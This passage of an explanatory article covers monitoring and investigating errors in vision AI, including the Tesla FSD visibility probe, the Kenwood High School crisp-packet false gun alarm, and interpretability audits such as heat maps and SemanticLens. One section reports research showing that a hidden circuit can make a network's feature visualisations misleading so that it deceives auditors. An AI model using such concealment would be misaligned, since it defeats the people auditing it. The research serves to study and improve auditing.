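The 200 pictures have to be a random sample of what the camera records. If staff label only pictures that triggered the sign, they will never see a missed deer, and the guarantee no longer applies. The average error rate since monitoring began responds slowly to a late failure. If the error rate is 4% for 50 weeks and then rises to 12%, the average takes another 17 weeks to pass 6%, even without any allowance for chance. The authority could start a new monitoring period every few months, but each one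 would bring its own risk of a false alarm.

Random samples need updating too. Kore and colleagues point out that a fixed mix of labelled cases can hide a change in the population. Suppose the detector misses 2% of deer on clear nights and 14% in fog, and each month the authority checks 90 deer from clear nights and 10 from foggy ones. It will report a miss rate of about 3.2%. If 40% of deer cross in fog during November, the true rate that month is 6.8%, but the authority will still report 3.2%. If a program extracts the labels from doctors' reports, as in the Canadian study, a change in how doctors write can also make the labels less accurate.

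### Whether a system detects that it can't see

Weekly statistics don't help a driver who has seconds to react. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, and the driver has to be ready to take over. Its degradation detection system is meant to recognise when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. The US regulator is investigating whether it does.

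NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 and has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until just before the crash. The agency also found other crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

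Tesla began developing an update to the detection software in June 2024. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. A company that can't reliably find its own failures in its records will also struggle to measure whether an update has reduced them.

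On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The investigation was still at that stage in October 2026 and covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The agency has not concluded that there is a defect.

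In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to warn the driver. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. The letter notes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD. Drivers have little reason to suspect a problem with the cameras while they can still see the road themselves.

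Poor visibility is hard to detect from the camera's picture alone, because a road with a vehicle hidden by fog can look much like an empty one. A roadside camera always faces the same scene, so the road authority can put a reflective post at the far end of the detection range, 80 metres away, and set the sign to show its general warning whenever the software can't find the post. Volunteers and the deer detector should both be tested when visibility is just good enough for the software to find the post, because it may still miss a deer in those conditions. A moving car has no fixed marker, so it needs another way to check its view, such as a second type of sensor.

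### Monitoring duties in Europe

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be monitored after sale, including AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. Under Article 72, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and follow a written monitoring plan. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and inform the provider and the authorities if it may pose a risk.

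The EU has postponed these duties through an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, The National Law Review reported that month. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, already requires makers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale.

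The AI Act doesn't specify whether a provider should track images, features, outputs or accuracy. The road authority should therefore specify in its contract which of these the provider has to track, who labels the random sample, who receives the alarms and how quickly someone has to respond.

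## Finding the cause of a wrong decision

Monitoring can show that a system makes more errors than before, but not why it made a particular one. An investigator has to explain both why the model gave the wrong answer and why the people and software around it acted on that answer. Outsiders could hardly separate these two questions in the robotaxi recalls. They are easier to separate for a false alarm at a school near Baltimore, because the school district, the supplier and a state inspector have all given accounts of it.

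### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's public schools use software from Omnilert to search their security camera pictures for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old sitting outside Kenwood High School with three friends and holding a packet of crisps. Omnilert's staff looked at the picture first. A spokesperson said that the object closely resembled a gun and that the staff verified the picture and forwarded it within seconds, according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes what happened next.

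| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The alert goes out for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 pm | The district's director of school safety, its safety manager and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The school's principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station |
| 7:23 pm | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

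Officers with drawn guns handcuffed the students and found no weapon.

Under the district's procedure, only its central safety staff decide whether an alert goes to the police, and everyone else receives it for information. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the procedure failed. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and stopped to enlarge the picture. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal said she noticed that message only after the police had cleared the grounds.

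The four students sued in November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, their complaint alleges that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent the school's officer a screenshot. The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

On either account, people corrected the recognition error within about two minutes, and the police came because a cancelled alert could still be opened and passed on. A more accurate gun detector would produce fewer false alarms, but any that remained could still be passed on to the police after being cancelled.

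### Reproducing the error and changing one thing at a time

The published explanations of the recognition error agree that the way Allen held the packet mattered, but disagree about whether its appearance did. The inspector general's office attributed the error to the position and angle of his hand, which he held near his hip with something extending slightly beyond the fingers, and not to the packet. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. An experiment could test whether the packet's appearance contributed to the error.

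The investigator first has to reproduce the error, using the original video frames and the same software version, settings and decision threshold. A screenshot from a phone won't do, because its compression and resolution are different. If the same frames no longer trigger an alert, something in the system has changed, and the investigator has to find that change before going further. It also helps to run the frames just before and after, because an alert that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next depends on a small difference between them.

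The next step is to edit copies of the picture, changing one property in each.

| Change | What it suggests if the score falls sharply |
|---|---|
| Turn the packet plain grey but keep its outline | The colours or print contributed |
| Remove the packet but leave the hand as it was | The hand alone is not enough |
| Move the hand and packet from the hip to the chest | The position contributed |
| Even out the light on the packet | Highlights or shadows contributed |
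| Make an equally large edit to a rucksack nearby | The model reacts to editing as such, so the other results mean little |

The investigator should record the score as well as whether an alert appears. If greying the packet lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.65 and the threshold is 0.60, the colours affected the score even though the alert still appears.

Changing one property at a time can miss cues that work together. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, found that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet used palm trees, carts and Indian people as evidence for the class "ox", because these often appear in the training photographs of oxen. They then generated pictures with these things but no ox. When a picture contained only one of the three, the network's "ox" score clearly distinguished it from pictures of real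 oxen, with an AUC above 0.98. When pictures contained all three, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five highest-scoring classes in more than half of them. An investigator who tested only palm trees could easily have missed their effect. At Kenwood, the edits should therefore include a few combinations, such as a grey packet at chest height.

A single image can't show how often the system makes the same mistake. The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, so investigators could check how many of the false ones show a hand held low with something sticking out. They would also need to know how common that pose is among all students on camera. If 40% of false alarms show a hand near the hip, that is little evidence that the pose triggers them if 40% of all students on camera hold their hands there.

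The investigation should produce a hypothesis specific enough to be proved wrong, for example that any dark object held at an angle near the hip raises the score, whatever its surface looks like. Staff can then film new scenes with phones, wallets and crisp packets, and write down beforehand which ones will trigger an alert if the hypothesis is right. The scenes should be new because someone who has studied one image for a week can find an explanation that fits only that image. The test should also include replica guns held in the same position, because a low, angled grip may be a partly valid sign of a gun, and a correction that removes these false alarms could make the system miss a real one.

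Allen's family suspects that the software is more likely to flag Black people. The inspector general found no bias and reportedly explained that the software looks at moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender. But knowing a program's purpose isn't enough to know which cues it uses. The X-ray networks described earlier could infer race from images in which radiologists can't see it, and Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in their ResNet-50 that responded to dark skin and contributed to the class "steel drum". Filming the same scenes with people of different skin tones and comparing the false alarms would test the family's suspicion more directly. The family also asks whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which this test couldn't answer.

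### Heat maps

A heat map, which marks the parts of an image that influenced the answer, is quick to make and often the first thing a supplier offers after an error. For the Kenwood picture, it might highlight Allen's hand and the packet. That result would fit both the inspector general's explanation and Omnilert's, so it wouldn't help an investigator choose between them. The investigator needs to know which property of the highlighted area mattered: its outline, colours, shine or angle to the body.

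Some heat maps don't even show the location reliably. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) notes that many methods for producing them failed simple sanity checks, which led researchers to develop more reliable methods. That is a good reason to follow DeGrave and colleagues, who edited the regions their heat maps had highlighted instead of relying on the maps alone.

The cause of a missed object is even harder to find. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a heat map may highlight what supports a class but can't show that evidence was absent. If the deer detector misses a fawn, the map for "no deer" may highlight the road or no particular area.

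That study examined whether heat maps help non-experts understand when a CNN will succeed or fail. Participants saw examples that resembled the picture in question, on the theory that people learn more from similar cases. The researchers concluded that the maps helped, but only to a limited extent. They also suspected that the choice of examples affects how people interpret a system, so a supplier who picks the examples for a demonstration can influence what the buyer believes.

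A buyer can test whether a product's heat maps help its staff by copying the experiment in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020). People estimated ages without help, with a model's prediction, or with both a prediction and a heat map. The predictions always came from the same good model, but the maps came from that model, from a model that relied on spurious cues, or from a random process. If control-room staff judge alerts equally well with real and random maps, the real ones aren't helping. If they trust the system just as much with random maps, they also wouldn't notice a faulty explanation.

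### Pictures made to excite a unit

Feature visualisation is a method for finding out what a single unit of the network, such as a neuron or filter, responds to in general. A program starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. For a unit that detects feathers, the result may look like a tangle of feathers.

Geirhos and colleagues built networks whose feature visualisations are misleading. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an older CNN. One part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from synthetic pictures with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit then passes on a feather unit's response to photographs and a doughnut unit's response to synthetic pictures. Visualising the new unit therefore produces a doughnut, although in use the unit responds to feathers. Adding such circuits to every unit in the last layer reduced the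 network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, a second method made the visualisations for all 512 units of a layer nearly identical without changing accuracy. A regulator therefore can't rely on feature visualisation to audit a model that someone else trained.

Most suppliers have no reason to build in a trick like this, so the results for an unaltered Inception-V1 matter more. The researchers made visualisations for the units that stand for whole classes, and compared how the network processed these pictures and real photographs. If $s_{\text{vis}}$ is the similarity between the responses to a class's visualisation and to its photographs, $s_{\text{same}}$ the similarity between photographs of one class, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ that between photographs of different classes, then their scale is

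$$\text{normalised similarity} = \frac{s_{\text{vis}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means the network processes the "cat" visualisation like another photograph of a cat, and 0 means it processes the visualisation like a photograph of something else. The value was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. The network gives the visualisation a high "cat" score largely through processing that it doesn't use for photographs of cats, much as the metamers described earlier match a photograph without looking like one.

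The picture that excites a unit most shows where a function reaches its maximum, and a function's maximum places few limits on its other values. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the pictures with the highest and lowest responses doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new picture's response will be closer to the highest or the lowest. The proof rules out only a guarantee, so the pictures may still be informative in practice. The researchers recommend using them, together with real photographs that excite the unit, to get ideas but not to confirm a hypothesis.

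### Giving internal features a name

Other methods test for a concept that an engineer chooses in advance. To find out whether the deer detector represents antlers, an engineer can collect pictures with and without them and train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the network's features. If the probe succeeds, the features contain information about antlers, but the detector may not use it. TCAV also measures whether the concept affects the detector's answer. Both methods test only concepts that someone thought of, so neither would have found palm trees in the "ox" class unless an engineer had already suspected them.

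Single neurons are hard to name because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's responses $\mathbf{h}$ as a combination of many features, with strengths $a_1, a_2, \dots$, most of which are zero for any one picture. In a common form, training minimises

$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - D\mathbf{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

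The columns of $D$ are the features. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second penalises using many features at once. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but a person or another model has to name them, and the name may not fit.

SemanticLens, the method that Dreyer and colleagues developed, automates the naming:

1. For each neuron, a program collects the photographs that excite it most and crops them to the part responsible. Thirty are enough for ImageNet.
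2. A vision-language model such as CLIP turns each crop into a code. The average of these codes, $\boldsymbol{\vartheta}$, represents the neuron.
3. The same model turns candidate labels such as "palm tree" into codes. The program gives each label a score, where $s$ measures how similar two codes are and $\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_0$ is the code of an empty label:

$$\text{score} = s(\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_{\text{label}}, \boldsymbol{\vartheta}) - s(\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_0, \boldsymbol{\vartheta})$$

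4. The neuron receives the label with the highest score, or none if no label does better than the empty one.
5. A separate calculation estimates how much each neuron contributes to a given answer.

An engineer can inspect the unlabeled neurons for cues that nobody expected, which is how the researchers found the palm trees. When they compared the network's neurons with lists of valid concepts for 26 ImageNet classes, they found that the network also relied on background or spurious concepts for every class, such as snow for "shovel".

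The labels still need checking. Dreyer and colleagues describe neuron 179 in one layer of their ResNet-50 as responding to long-haired animals on grass, but elsewhere in the paper as responding to an Indian person. The numbering may be wrong, or the neuron may respond to both, in which case either label alone would mislead. Two neurons with the same label can also have different functions. For example, one may respond to a zebra's stripes and another to a fish's. The method also works less well on vision transformers, where operators may need it most, because the researchers found that neurons in these models usually had less clear meanings than those in large CNNs.

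### Auditing a skin-cancer model against doctors' criteria

Dermatologists look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, with the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter, evolving). Dreyer and colleagues used SemanticLens to check whether a VGG-16 trained on photographs of skin lesions had learned corresponding features. They wrote labels such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and others for things that shouldn't matter, such as hairs, rulers and plasters. The vision-language model that supplied the codes had also been trained on images of skin lesions.

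The network had neurons for several of the medical signs, but also for reddish skin, blue plasters and the scale bar of a ruler. Reddish skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while rulers counted slightly towards melanoma. A plaster beside a melanoma could therefore make the network more likely to miss the cancer.

The researchers tried two corrections. In one, they switched off the 40 neurons (of 512 in the layer before the answer) whose labels matched the unwanted cues. In the other, they retrained the network after removing photographs with such artefacts and pasting artefacts at random onto others, so that a plaster no longer predicted the diagnosis. Both corrections improved accuracy on clean photographs, and accuracy for melanoma rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

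They then added plasters, rulers and a red tint to clean test photographs. The network with 40 neurons switched off was still highly sensitive to them, and the red tint alone reduced its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining made a large difference. The labels had identified real problems, but the remaining neurons evidently carried much of the same information. In a test using only the clean photographs, switching off the neurons would have appeared to work.

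The human rule is itself an imperfect standard. "Evolving" means that a lesion changes over time, which a single photograph can't show, so the researchers used a crusty surface as a substitute. A network that matches every criterion may still weigh them badly. It may also use a valid sign that dermatologists don't know, which this kind of audit would class as "unexpected", along with the palm trees. Finding out whether such a sign is valid requires a biopsy or another independent diagnosis.

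### When a human reviewer can correct the error

At Kenwood, reviewers could correct the software because a careful observer could see the crisp packet and they had a minute or two to look. Omnilert's staff still forwarded the picture, and the district's staff then cancelled the alert. The two groups may have applied different standards. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that its system sends people anything that could be a firearm, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome.

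That policy creates a lot of work. The students' lawyer claims that the county has 12 false alarms a day. At that rate, each of the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted would raise a false alarm only about once in two years, but the safety staff would still have to review more than 4,000 a year. Fewer than 1% of all alerts required a call to the police, so a reviewer who has cancelled hundreds in a row still has to watch for a real one.

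Reviewers can't help when the software sends no alert. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots within 17 seconds, killing another student and then himself. The school also used Omnilert's software, but the gun wasn't visible to the cameras running it, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), so a more careful reviewer would have made no difference. Even if the first alert had come with the first shot, a check as quick as the one at Kenwood would have taken longer than the shooting.

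Review also fails when the reviewer can't see the cue that led to the decision. A radiologist who sees nothing suspicious in a flagged mammogram can't tell whether the program has picked up a tumour or a quirk of the X-ray machine. Rejecting every such alert would miss any cancers that only the program can detect, and accepting them all would lead to many needless recalls. The radiologist needs further evidence, such as another type of scan.

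The authority should let the deer detector light up the sign immediately, because a driver doing 80 kilometres an hour covers 80 metres in under four seconds, which leaves no time for anyone to check the alert first. A worker watching the camera can then switch the sign off if a bush triggered it. The worker won't hear about deer that the detector missed, so the authority has to find those in its random sample of labelled pictures.

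The result of a correct review also has to reach everyone who might act on the alert. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format, and train executive staff and police twice a year. Training helps only if people remember it under stress, so a design change would be more dependable. The link in the original message could open a page with the alert's current status across the picture, so that anyone who opened it after 7:06 would have seen "cancelled" before seeing the hand. The district could test this by staging a false alarm and counting how many of the 15 recipients know ten minutes later that it has been cancelled.
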